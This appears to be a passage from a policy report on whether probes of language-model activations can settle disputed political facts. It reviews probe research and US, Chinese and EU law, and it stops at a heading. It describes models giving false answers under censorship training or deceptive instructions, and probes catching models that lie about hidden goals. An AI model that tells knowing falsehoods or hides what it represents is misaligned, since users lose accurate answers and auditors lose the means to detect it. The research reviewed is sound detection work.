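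The other explanation is that the probe partly detects the answer the model is about to give. Without a persona, the model would usually affirm the true statements in the label set and reject the false ones, so the labels can't separate truth from the model's upcoming answer. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) told models to judge statements honestly, neutrally or deceptively. The deceptive instruction cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on simple statements from 97 to 10 percent, but linear probes could predict the "True" or "False" output in all three conditions. If Kozlowski and colleagues' probes picked up the same signal, the readings under the conservative persona may reflect the role-played answer the model was about to give more than a change in what it represents as true.

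### Is the lean bias or accuracy?

Without a persona, the probes rated most of the liberal claims as true, and the model's answers leaned the same way. The experiment's labels record who was expected to endorse a statement, not whether it is true. The results are therefore not evidence that the model is biased or that liberals are right, although partisans could report them as proof of either.

Suppose a probe rates 70 of 100 liberal claims and 40 of 100 conservative claims as true. If those 110 claims are true and the rest are false, the probe has made no mistakes, and the gap comes entirely from the choice of claims. If instead 55 claims on each side are true, the probe has accepted at least 15 false liberal claims and rejected at least 15 true conservative ones. Telling these cases apart requires knowing which claims are true.

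In an earlier paper, *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to favour truth and then tested them for political bias. Reward models score text, and developers use the scores to train chatbots. The researchers trained three sizes of a model called Pythia on four sets of true and false statements, covering science, Wikipedia facts, common misconceptions and everyday knowledge. Each reward model then scored 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements, matched by topic.

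Left-leaning statements scored higher on average than right-leaning ones in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and training set, and the gap usually grew with model size. The Pythia models had no earlier training on human preferences, so paid raters' preferences can't explain the result.

Fulay and colleagues tested two other explanations but did not determine the cause. They found political content in about 2 percent of one training set and under 1 percent of the others, and the lean persisted after they removed it. They also considered style, since words such as "not" might be more common in both false and right-leaning statements. A crude model that learned only from three-word sequences showed a similar lean for the everyday facts, but not consistently for the other three sets.

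The lean was strongest on labor unions, and it reversed on taxes and the death penalty. This pattern is hard to explain if training for truth simply reveals which side is right, because whether a state should execute murderers is largely a question of values, which training on science questions can't settle. A more modest explanation is that accurate factual writing and certain political positions often come from the same kinds of source, so a model trained to favour one also learns to favour the other. That would fit the text interpretation of probes, but nobody has tested it on these models.

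Later studies have also found a left lean, but they have not settled its cause. In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers with the positions of German political parties and found that the lean was strongest in larger models. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) treats the lean as well established but acknowledges research in which models took right-leaning stances on some topics.

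*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests two sources for models' left lean. Training text, especially in English, may skew liberal, and it may also reflect an expert consensus that coincides with progressive views on some questions. Only the second would make the lean a sign of accuracy. The study also found that models leaned furthest left in English, while answers in languages such as Turkish and Romanian were sometimes centrist or right-leaning. Accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because the facts don't change with the language.

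None of this research sorted political claims by whether they were true. A better experiment would use settled claims, with equal numbers uncomfortable for each side, and count the probe's errors in each direction. It would still need labels that both sides accept.

### How a conversation changes the reading

Context other than a persona prompt can also change a probe's reading. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to yes-or-no questions and tracked the readings as a conversation developed. For each question, they subtracted the probe's score for the wrong answer from its score for the right one, then added up the differences. A positive total means the probe tends to score right answers higher than wrong ones, and a negative total means the reverse.

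In their first test, the researchers told Google's Gemma 3 27B that it was "opposite day" and it should give the opposite of every real answer. After a few exchanges the total turned negative, even for basic science. The researchers suspected that the probe was tracking the expected answer rather than the fact, so they refitted it with opposite-day examples in the training data.

The improved probe failed in a different way when the researchers replayed two conversations, one in which a chatbot discusses its own consciousness and one in which it promotes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The probe's readings on general science questions stayed roughly the same, but its readings on the subject of each conversation reversed. The model's accuracy on questions about chakras also fell from 78 percent to zero, while its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99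 to 95 percent.

Lampinen and colleagues attribute the change to role-play rather than a new belief. When the model played both sides of an argument about machine consciousness, the readings shifted back and forth as the speaker changed. Science-fiction stories had much less effect than conversations in which the model appeared to have taken a position. The inversion was somewhat weaker in a 12-billion-parameter version, and the 4-billion-parameter version changed little. The team tested only a few conversations, none of them about party politics.

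Subtle cues might have similar effects. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025), which studied answers to a political orientation test rather than activations, found that personas shifted larger models further. Occupations and interests in a persona description were associated with political shifts, as were explicit ideological labels. A public agency that gave its chatbot a job title for nonpartisan reasons could therefore still shift the chatbot's answers, and perhaps its probe readings.

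The obvious way to check a probe is to test it on ordinary facts in the same context. In both the persona and conversation experiments, the probes would have passed that test even though their readings on the disputed subject moved from one side to the other. This is worrying because an auditor who relied on the test could certify a reading as accurate when another prompt could reverse it.

Context that should make no difference can also affect a reading. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, measured how far a sentence moved a probe's reading for the statement that followed it. Learning that four children are playing in water, for example, should raise the reading for "The children are wet." The researchers then replaced the relevant sentence with an unrelated one, or with random characters, and divided the resulting change by the change that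 the relevant sentence had caused:

ratio = |reading after irrelevant text − reading alone| / |reading after relevant text − reading alone|.

A good probe should have a ratio near 0. Probes trained on statements without context often had a ratio close to 1, meaning that irrelevant text moved their readings about as much as relevant evidence did. Training on statements in context helped. For one probe on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, it lowered the ratio for unrelated sentences from 0.90 to 0.58, which is still a large effect for text with no bearing on the claim.

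Schouten and colleagues also found signs that models trained to follow instructions are more likely to represent an earlier assertion as true, even when it conflicts with the model's own assessment. A user who opens with "Since the election was stolen" might therefore affect the probe's readings on the statements that follow.

Probes may also become less reliable when evidence is added to the prompt, as many chatbots do when they search the web. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, compared the direction that separates true from false answers with and without supporting documents. On several models, the two directions moved further apart in the later layers for political claims checked by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation. The same happened when a document contradicted what the model had learned in training. The researchers suggest that the model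 may still be processing the conflict in those layers. A probe built without documents could therefore be a poor guide when documents matter most, such as when they contradict the model's training.

Even asking the model to assess a statement can change the truth direction. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, fitted probes to plain statements about cities, and then to the same statements preceded by the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the two directions were almost perpendicular, so they had very little in common.

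Poulis and colleagues also found that probes performed poorly on claims that combine several facts. A probe trained on statements about whether two cities are in a given country scored 0.57 on statements that required counting across five cities, where 0.5 is guessing. A probe trained directly on the five-city statements scored 0.82, so the models encoded some of the information, but in a different direction. Many political claims also combine several facts. For example, "Illegal votes exceeded the margin in three states" requires multiple totals and comparisons. The experiment used models with at most 9 billion parameters, and larger models may do better.

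*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that consistent truth directions appear in more capable models and not in weaker ones, although it cautions that the probes may not be measuring truth. But Lampinen and colleagues found that the larger Gemma models changed more during a conversation. Probes may therefore give cleaner readings of more capable models on isolated facts, and less stable ones when those models play a role.

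Comparing two answers in the same context is a partial remedy. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) append a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", score the activations once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and subtract one score from the other. This cancels any shift that the context adds equally to both scores, but it doesn't correct a reversal. Lampinen and colleagues also subtracted one answer's score from the other's, and their totals still changed sign.

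### Models that repeat an official position

In the experiments so far, researchers told the models which role to play. Some Chinese open-weight models repeat their government's positions without such instruction, because of how their developers trained them. Casademunt and colleagues used these models to test whether outsiders can detect suppressed knowledge.

The researchers started with 960 questions on 12 subjects that Chinese models are likely to censor, including Tiananmen, Xinjiang, Falun Gong and COVID-19. They kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, used ten to tune their methods, and tested on the remaining 90. Because the scoring treated a refusal as better than a false answer, the selection favoured questions the model answered falsely over ones it refused to answer. The error rates therefore do not show how Qwen models handle Chinese politics in general.

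The team compared the answers with more than 1,500 reference facts. Qwen3-32B contradicted at least one of these facts in 37 percent of its responses, compared with 45 percent for the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B and 4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini.

The researchers tested whether the Qwen models had the missing knowledge by changing how they presented the questions and by training the models further on examples of honesty. After this training, the smaller model supplied 73 percent of the reference facts in ten attempts at each question, up from 26 percent. The examples were unrelated to the censored subjects, so the model must already have had the facts. No method eliminated false answers, but the most effective ones also worked on much larger models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and MiniMax.

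The researchers then tested ways to detect the false answers. In self-classification, they showed a model its own answer as though another model had written it and asked whether it was accurate. They also trained a linear probe on 306 pairs of examples unrelated to China. As a benchmark, they had GPT-4.1-mini classify the same answers.

| Model tested | Detection method | Untruthful answers flagged | Truthful answers wrongly flagged | Balanced accuracy |
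|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Self-classification | 80.9% | 8.3% | 86.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | Linear probe | 85.7% | 43.0% | 71.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1-mini | 89.8% | 6.1% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Self-classification | 95.5% | 29.0% | 83.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Linear probe | 68.7% | 3.2% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | GPT-4.1-mini | 99.1% | 6.5% | 96.3% |

Balanced accuracy averages the share of untruthful answers flagged and the share of truthful answers not flagged, so guessing would score 50 percent. By this measure, asking the model beat the probe clearly on the larger Qwen and slightly on the smaller one. But the wording mattered a great deal. When the researchers asked the smaller model directly whether its last response contained inaccuracies, balanced accuracy fell to 34.4 percent.

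The probe's false alarms would be a serious problem in an audit. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers and ten are untruthful. At the rates for Qwen3-32B, the probe would flag about nine of the ten, along with 39 of the 90 truthful answers, so fewer than one in five flagged answers would be untruthful. At the rates for the smaller model, about 70 percent of flagged answers would be untruthful, but the probe would miss three of the ten.

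The researchers set the probe's threshold so it would flag only 1 percent of ordinary chatbot responses. It flagged 43 percent of Qwen3-32B's truthful answers, which suggests that the sensitive subjects themselves raised the scores.

It's also doubtful that this probe detects truth. Each training pair used the same sentence twice, such as one naming the blue whale as the largest mammal, once after an instruction to be accurate and once after an instruction to be inaccurate. The probe therefore learned to tell the instructions apart. It scored 0.61 on the larger Qwen and 0.53 on the smaller one at separating right from wrong answers on TruthfulQA, the collection of common misconceptions, where guessing would score 0.5. These poor scores weaken Casademunt and colleagues' argument that the probe's success on censored answers is evidence that the models represent which of those answers are true.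 The probe may instead be detecting something shared by answers given under an instruction to mislead and answers shaped by censorship training.

### Who supplied the answer key

American models produced nearly all of the reference material. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote the questions, and GPT-4.1-mini answered each of them 20 times. GPT-5.2 then extracted individual facts from those answers, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash checked them. A fact had to appear in at least three of the 20 answers to be kept. Gemini 3 Flash also graded the Qwen models' responses.

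For many of the facts, the source makes little practical difference. Anyone can check the date of Liu Xiaobo's detention without relying on an American chatbot. Other entries are more interpretive, such as the claim that the lack of a transparent investigation into a 2019 incident at a Hong Kong metro station "further entrenched public suspicion". This is a judgement about cause and public opinion, and although it may well be right, a Chinese official would have reasonable grounds to ask why two American companies' models should make it. If both models learned from much the same text, repeated answers from one and approval from the other are not independent evidence.

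*Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters* (2026) uses a more traceable method. It covers only 31 facts on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, but checks them against the BBC, Reuters and academic sources. A critic can look up and dispute a news report more easily than a model's confidence score. The sources are still mostly Western, so traceability would not by itself persuade the Chinese government.

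The same work shows that suppression can vary within a single subject, so one reading for a subject such as Tiananmen can hide differences. An 8-billion-parameter model ranked the true statement that the Chinese government deployed troops against civilian protesters at Tiananmen above three false alternatives. But it failed the equivalent test for the statement that mainland China censors discussion of the massacre.

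### Detecting suppression and ruling on truth

The Qwen experiments suggest that an adjudicator could use evidence from inside a model to check whether a chatbot's answers contradict what the model otherwise represents as true, although the method is still error-prone. They offer little support for using that evidence to decide whether an official position is correct.

Hollinsworth and colleagues define "knowing falsehoods" as statements that the model believes are false, even if they are objectively true. One of their criteria for belief is a change in behaviour, which researchers can test without knowing the correct answer. If a model gives one answer under some pressure or incentive, and reliably gives the opposite answer when the researchers remove only that pressure, they treat the second answer as its belief.

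In the case of the health department's chatbot, an auditor might find that the model favours an animal origin for COVID-19 until the department's instructions tell it to favour a laboratory. The auditor would then have good evidence that the instructions caused the answer. The laboratory account could still be correct. The possible outcomes are:

| Does the answer change when the pressure is removed? | The official claim is true | The official claim is false |
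|---|---|---|
| Yes | Suppression found, although users got a correct answer | Suppression found, and users got a false answer |
| No | No suppression found, and users got a correct answer | No suppression found, although users got a false answer |

An adjudicator can use the test to determine which row applies, but not which column. A developer could also avoid detection by changing the model's training text so thoroughly that no conflicting knowledge remains. The model would then repeat the official claim with or without pressure, and its probe readings might agree with that claim.

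Probes are getting better at detecting this kind of contradiction. In the UK researchers' tests, probes did poorly on models with hidden goals. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained more complex probes on 163,016 transcripts and got strong results in the same setting. In one test, two models denied having a hidden goal in the same words, but only one was telling the truth. A randomly chosen lie scored higher than a randomly chosen honest denial 99.5 percent of the time. Their probes also detected lies that open-weight models told under pressure about politically sensitive topics.

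The hidden-goal result is strong partly because researchers knew which goal each model had. In a political audit, someone has to decide what counts as the model's normal state, and Kozlowski and colleagues' results show how much the findings depend on that decision. Suppose a conservative broadcaster gives its chatbot a conservative persona. If an auditor compares the chatbot's answers with readings taken without the persona, many answers will look like suppression. If the auditor takes the readings with the persona in place, the persona will have shifted the answers and readings together, and the auditor may find little to report. Neither comparison is obviously right, because the model without a persona has its own political lean.

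Any rule for such audits would therefore have to specify the baseline prompt before the test, because whoever chooses the persona has some control over the result. It would also have to define which kinds of pressure are improper. A company may legitimately tell its chatbot to follow a house style or avoid medical advice. In China, content rules restrict what developers' models may output, so a finding of suppression in a Chinese model might show only that its developer had obeyed the law.

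## What does the law already demand of AI answers?

US officials have already written rules about which influences on a chatbot's answers are improper. Some apply to models the federal government buys, and others, still in draft, would apply to models companies sell to the public. These rules cover what a model outputs and why, not its activations, but a probe reading could still become evidence under them.

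### Rules for the models the government buys

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", on July 23, 2025. It sets two principles for the language models that federal agencies procure. The truth-seeking principle requires a model to be truthful when a user asks for facts or analysis, and to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". The ideological neutrality principle bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

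If the health department's chatbot stated flatly that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, the answer would seem to breach the truth-seeking principle, because the reliable information is incomplete. This would be so even though the laboratory account is the department's official position, and even if that account later proved correct. The answer would breach the neutrality principle only if a developer had deliberately built the judgment in and the user could not see it. A truth probe could not establish the breach of the truth-seeking principle, because it cannot show that a question is unsettled.

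Neutrality is hard to define, and many critics think it impossible, as Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* acknowledges. The order itself is not neutral. Three US digital rights groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), point out in joint comments to a federal regulator that the order lists ideas the administration objects to, including critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism. They concede that the order may well be lawful for the government's own purchases, since a government can generally choose which speech to endorse. A vendor might still suspect that agencies will look harder for slant in one direction than the other.

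The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal spending and procurement, turned the principles into contract terms on December 11, 2025. Its memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), directs agencies to put the principles into every new contract for a language model and, where practicable, into existing ones. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their procurement policies. The memo does not apply to national security systems, and it expires after two years unless the office's director decides otherwise.

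Agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model and its evaluations, user guides, and a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles. A general email inbox is enough for these reports. Each agency must also give its own users a process for reporting violations.

An agency that wants more assurance can ask about anything the developer did that affects factual accuracy. It can request the system prompt (standing instructions a model receives before the user's question), the methods and results of political bias tests, and a list of the outputs that filters block. It can also ask about changes the developer made to comply with any government other than the US federal one, including those of Colorado and China.

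The agency can terminate the contract for default only if someone identifies a violation and the vendor refuses to correct it, so one bad answer is not grounds for termination by itself.

Vought also advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, making vendors disclose "sensitive technical data, such as specific model weights". Neither list of disclosures requires access to activations, so a vendor can comply with documents and test results alone.

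The memo creates no independent adjudicator, and in practice the agency decides whether an answer violates the principles. In the hypothetical complaint, the health department holds the official position, bought the chatbot, may have written its instructions and would judge any violation. If the department's prompt caused the answer, the vendor could reasonably argue that it had encoded nothing. If the department had built the model itself, there would be no vendor to penalise.

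### The Federal Trade Commission's theory

On the day of Vought's memo, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which extended the argument about truthful AI to the private market. It directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, to address state laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs of AI models". The Commission responded on July 1, 2026 with a draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Two Republican commissioners approved it 2–0, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026).

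The Commission starts from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. Under the test it has used since 1984, a claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and if it is material, meaning it matters to the consumer's decisions.

The Commission then looks for the claim in AI companies' marketing. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) reports that the draft cites Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". The Commission also sees an implied claim in selling AI as a tool for solving problems. It concludes from all this that consumers reasonably expect a system to aim for the best output its technical limits allow.

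The most accurate output is not always the best. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* quotes a passage of the draft stating that users may expect a balance of accuracy, clarity and brevity, or ask for something deliberately untrue for entertainment.

Output steering is a developer's deliberate shaping of a model's answers toward a chosen objective. It is allegedly deceptive when users neither expect the objective nor know about it. The Commission's example is a company that trains its model to correct what the developers see as "historical injustices" in the facts. The model replaces a correct answer with a different one, while the company still advertises accuracy.

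The draft cites a statistic that more than 90 percent of users do no further fact-checking as evidence that steering would matter to them. According to PPC Land, the statistic comes from a *Forbes* column citing Anthropic research, so the Commission is relying on it at third hand.

Ordinary mistakes are not the target. If a model invents a court case because of its technical limits, the Commission does not treat the error alone as deception. The cause of the answer and what the company told its users therefore matter more than whether the answer is false:

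| Why the model gives the answer | What the company tells users | Deceptive under the draft? |
|---|---|---|
| A technical limitation produces an error | Nothing about this error | Generally not |
| The user asks for fiction | Nothing | No |
| The developer puts a political aim ahead of accuracy | Nothing | Yes |
| The developer puts a political aim ahead of accuracy | A line in the terms of service | Probably |
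| The developer puts a political aim ahead of accuracy | A prominent, persistent notice | Probably not |
| The developer alters accurate answers to comply with a state law | Nothing | Yes |

A company can therefore keep its political aim if it is open about that aim. The notice must be clear enough to change what users expect, and more prominent and persistent the further the product departs from ordinary expectations. By this reasoning, a conservative broadcaster could give its chatbot a conservative persona and advertise it as conservative, but selling the same chatbot as a neutral source of facts would be risky.

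The draft also covers companies that change outputs in response to political or public pressure, according to Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington. This could be awkward for the administration, because the Commission's theory would also seem to cover a developer that altered its consumer chatbot to satisfy federal buyers under Executive Order 14319 and did not tell consumers. This is an inference, since the published summaries of the draft do not address the case.

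The draft would not create new legal duties even if the Commission adopted it. A policy statement is normally an agency's least binding form of guidance, as the law firm BCLP notes in *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026), and agencies do not usually seek public comment on one. The comment period closed on July 31, 2026, and at the end of August the Federal Register still listed the document as proposed. It is unclear whether the Commission has since adopted a final version.

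### Why investigators might want a probe reading

The Commission has not proposed using truth probes, but they would probably appeal to anyone trying to prove steering. A wrong answer looks the same whether it comes from a technical error or a deliberate choice. If a probe suggests that the model represents a statement as true while its answer contradicts it, an investigator could argue that somebody suppressed the accurate answer.

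The Qwen experiments showed that such suppression happens, and that a probe is an error-prone way to detect it. Even if a probe's reading reliably disagreed with the model's answer, that would not show who caused the disagreement or why. This matters because the Commission's theory depends on the developer's purpose.

Company documents would usually be better evidence of purpose than a probe reading. Instructions to the people who rate a model's answers, or emails about why a system prompt changed, could show directly what a developer wanted. The Commission can compel companies to provide information, and in 2025 it ordered seven companies that run consumer chatbots to report on their safety practices. The law firm Steptoe, in *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* (2026), advises companies to consider whether their internal documents identify competing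 objectives. Companies that follow this advice will create records that an investigator would ask for. A probe reading might justify requesting those records but could not replace them.

Zweifel-Keegan suggests that "accuracy" in the draft could mean either that a model faithfully reflects its training data or that the data itself reflects reality. A truth probe is better suited to checking faithfulness to training data, but under that reading a model that faithfully repeated a popular falsehood would count as accurate. If accuracy means matching reality, the investigator needs evidence from outside the model.

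Agencies would also have trouble getting the access a probe needs, because Vought's advice discourages them from demanding the weights of a model they buy. They could instead ask the vendor to run a probe and report the results, as the memo already lets them do with bias tests. But the vendor would then choose the label set, the layer and the baseline prompt unless the agency specified them.

The models that are easiest to probe are largely outside these contract rules. The memo exempts models that agencies acquire under free open-source licences, although it still advises agencies to check them before use. Its procurement advice also does not apply when an agency assesses an AI provider as the target of an enforcement action. An enforcement agency could therefore seek access to a closed model's weights, though the company would probably resist, citing trade secrets.

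### No unaltered model to return to

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue that the phrase "suppression of accuracy" wrongly implies that an accurate model existed before someone interfered with it. A language model's initial training teaches it statistical patterns in text, and the result is unsuitable for most practical tasks. Developers then train it further to answer questions, take turns in a conversation and produce the kinds of response people prefer. Every stage involves human judgement, so the Commission cannot order a developer to return to a purely factual version. The law firm ZwillGen, in *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), likewise argues that the draft misunderstands how developers build AI systems.

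The Commission's best answer is that it is comparing what a company promised with what the company deliberately did, which doesn't require an unaltered model. In 2016 it sued Volkswagen over "clean diesel" advertisements for cars whose software cheated emissions tests, even though car engines are also full of design choices. A developer that secretly instructs its model to override answers the developer knows to be correct could be in a similar position.

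This is a good answer for blatant cases, but regulators could measure Volkswagen's emissions against a legal limit, and nobody has an equivalent way to measure a chatbot's politics. A truth probe cannot provide one, because there is no neutral baseline prompt for the Commission to use. The draft also doesn't define where routine safety training ends and ideological steering begins, according to PPC Land. A developer that trains its model to be cautious about medical claims could not be sure whether that counted as ideological steering.

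The joint commenters also object that the draft cites no survey or complaint data to show what consumers expect. The slogans it quotes differ, since "truth-seeking" and "safe, accurate, and secure" are not the same promise. The Commission can reply that it has long found implied claims in advertisements without a survey when their meaning is reasonably clear. That reply might work for a company that prominently advertises accuracy, but it is less convincing as a reason to assume that every AI company has made the same promise to everyone.

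### Who decides what is accurate?

A more basic objection is that the government would be judging the truth of private speech. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (2026), Noble and Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) write that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth". In their joint comments, EFF and the other signers imagine the same policy for newspapers. A federal agency would tell a paper that put ideology ahead of accuracy to change its editing or carry a prominent disclaimer, which few people would regard as ordinary consumer protection.

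The joint commenters rely partly on *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about receiving military medals. The lead opinion rejected the idea that the government can punish statements simply because they are false, but it left room for laws against fraud and other falsehoods that cause specific harm.

That exception gives the Commission its best answer, which is that it is policing the claims companies make to sell a product, not the truth of each answer the product gives. Critics accept part of this argument. Sayyed (2026), in comments published by the think tank TechFreedom, agrees that AI products are not exempt from Section 5. The joint commenters also support cases against specific false claims, such as DoNotPay's claim that its chatbot could replace a lawyer.

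The answer is strongest if the Commission can prove a hidden objective without deciding which output is correct. An internal instruction to favour one party's candidates would be enough, whether or not the answers were true. But in the draft's own example, a correct answer is replaced with a different one, so somebody has to decide which answer was correct. The public record would settle that for the 2020 fraud claim, but not for the origin of COVID-19.

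A settled factual record may not protect an accurate chatbot from officials who reject that record. The joint commenters warn that a future Commission could use the same power against a model's answers on climate science or vaccine safety. They also worry that vague rules would invite informal pressure on developers. Trump gave his election security address just over two weeks after the draft, so the risk is not limited to later administrations. The Commission would still have to show that the developer had a hidden objective, but an investigation can be costly even for a company that eventually wins.

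Two think tanks share the civil liberties groups' objection. In its *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026), the free-market R Street Institute shares the Commission's concern about state regulation. It cites more than 1,800 pending AI-related laws, mostly state proposals, and argues that companies cannot build fifty versions of one model. But it says the Commission should deal narrowly with state interference in interstate commerce and avoid "algorithmic speech policing at the federal level". The libertarian Cato Institute agrees that state laws raise free speech problems but urges the Commission to use Section 5 with restraint.

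The Commission could reply to R Street that it is not telling developers which views their models may express. A company can pursue whatever objective it likes, as long as its marketing is honest. In *AI Transparency*, the conservative America First Policy Institute similarly argues for disclosure because the public can see little of the values and objectives that companies build into their systems. The Commission's reply answers R Street only if the disclosure is simple and predictable. If officials can decide afterwards that a notice was too small or badly worded, they can still influence what the model outputs.

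### Discrimination law and compulsory disclosure

The draft treats editorial decisions and conduct together, but the ACLU (2026), another civil liberties group, distinguishes them. It compares a developer's decisions about a chatbot's topics, tone and sources to a newspaper's editorial decisions. It considers using a model to reject job applicants or set credit terms to be conduct, which the government can regulate like any other business activity.

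The draft singles out Colorado's AI law as a possible cause of steering. The revised law, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, regulates automated decisions and extends liability for discriminatory outcomes to developers. The Commission argues that a company worried about that liability might suppress accurate results and hide the change from users. It also argues that complying with Colorado's law would be no defence, because federal law overrides state law where the two conflict.

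The ACLU replies that the Commission has no evidence that consumers expect AI systems to ignore discrimination law. It adds that an unregulated system is not necessarily accurate. For example, a LinkedIn algorithm recommended men over women because men searched for jobs more aggressively, not because they were better qualified. Correcting that pattern would make the recommendations reflect qualifications more accurately.

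The Commission's best answer is that it objects to companies concealing changes to their outputs, whatever the reason for the changes. A company could follow Colorado's law and tell users how doing so affects the product. But this answer weakens the Commission's claim that federal law overrides Colorado's. If a company can comply with both by publishing a notice, the conflict largely disappears, unless the state forbids the notice or federal law protects something more than honest marketing. No court has ruled on the Commission's theory.

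The disclosure requirement raises a separate free speech problem. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about Florida and Texas laws on content moderation, the Supreme Court said that platforms engage in protected expression when they select and arrange other people's posts, and that correcting the balance of private opinion is not the government's job. The ACLU argues that developers' choices about speech deserve similar protection, and that the draft's open-ended disclosure standard would let the Commission police those choices indirectly.

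The Commission can answer that Florida and Texas tried to change what platforms carried, while the Commission would let developers keep their chosen outputs. *Moody* also did not decide how free speech law applies to chatbots. In a separate opinion, Justice Barrett questioned whether a platform makes the same kind of expressive choice when it leaves moderation decisions to an AI. But the required notice may itself be contested speech, because a company that believes its model is accurate would have to announce that it had put ideology first.

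Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF think it would be safer to require companies to disclose facts that they do not have to interpret. US courts generally allow the government to require disclosure of "purely factual and uncontroversial information" in commercial settings. A company's existing system prompt might qualify, and under Executive Order 14319, federal vendors can already be open about ideological judgments by disclosing their system prompts. In a 2026 study that the groups cite, 89 percent of participants supported some disclosure of system prompts.

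The joint commenters are more cautious about compulsory benchmark scores, because researchers often cannot show that a benchmark measures what it is meant to measure. The same objection would apply even more strongly to a public label showing a probe reading. A company can report as fact that a particular probe returned 0.71 for a particular sentence, but calling that number a measure of truth is an interpretation, and the company would have good grounds to contest a rule that required it to describe the number that way.

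### China requires accuracy and political conformity

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 15, 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They prohibit content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system or undermines national unity, and they require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and take effective measures to make output more accurate and reliable. An earlier draft would have required generated content to be true and accurate.

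The measures do not specify which duty prevails when an accurate answer contradicts an official position, but the political duty has stronger enforcement. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report the matter to the authorities, whereas the accuracy duty requires only that the provider take effective steps.

Technical requirements that a Chinese standards committee issued in 2024 give developers reason to train models to give approved answers as well as to refuse. A model must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should refuse, but it may refuse no more than 5 percent of another set, which includes questions about China's political system and history. A developer therefore cannot comply by having its model avoid politics altogether. This may be partly why Qwen models sometimes give false answers about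 sensitive events instead of refusing, though the experiments did not test that explanation.

The same probe result could have opposite legal uses in the two countries. If a model's activations conflict with its answer, a US investigator might suspect hidden steering, while a Chinese regulator might see a sign that the model still contains unwanted knowledge and ask the developer to remove it. This is an inference, and no Chinese regulator is known to use truth probes this way.

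### EU law does not impose a general duty of truth

The European Union's AI Act does not require a general-purpose chatbot to give true answers. Its accuracy requirement applies to high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, and concerns how well a system performs its intended task. The high-risk list also includes systems intended to influence elections or how people vote, but a chatbot that merely answers a question about election fraud would not normally count as one. The Act also requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI and to label some AI-generated content, but these rules do not require the content to be true.

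Other EU laws cover particular kinds of falsehood or risk. Data protection law requires personal data to be accurate, so it could apply if a chatbot falsely said that a named official had rigged an election. It would not normally apply to a claim that massive fraud occurred, because that claim identifies nobody. The Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate, but does not make every false statement illegal.

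EU consumer law comes closest to the American theory because it prohibits businesses from misleading people about the main characteristics of a product. A European consumer authority could probably argue that a company had advertised a neutral chatbot while secretly steering its answers. The authority would still need to prove what the company promised and what it did, and a probe reading would be no better proof of either than in the United States.

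## What did fact-checking show about ruling on disputed facts?

None of these laws provides a method for deciding whether a disputed statement is true. Professional fact-checkers do have methods, and in 2016 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began attaching penalties to their verdicts. Their record is probably the closest precedent for a system that would act on probe readings. The comparison is limited because a fact-checker can call a county clerk, while a truth probe can only measure a model. But many complaints about fact-checking concern which claims get checked and what happens after the rating, and those problems would remain if a probe supplied the rating.

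### How Meta's programme works

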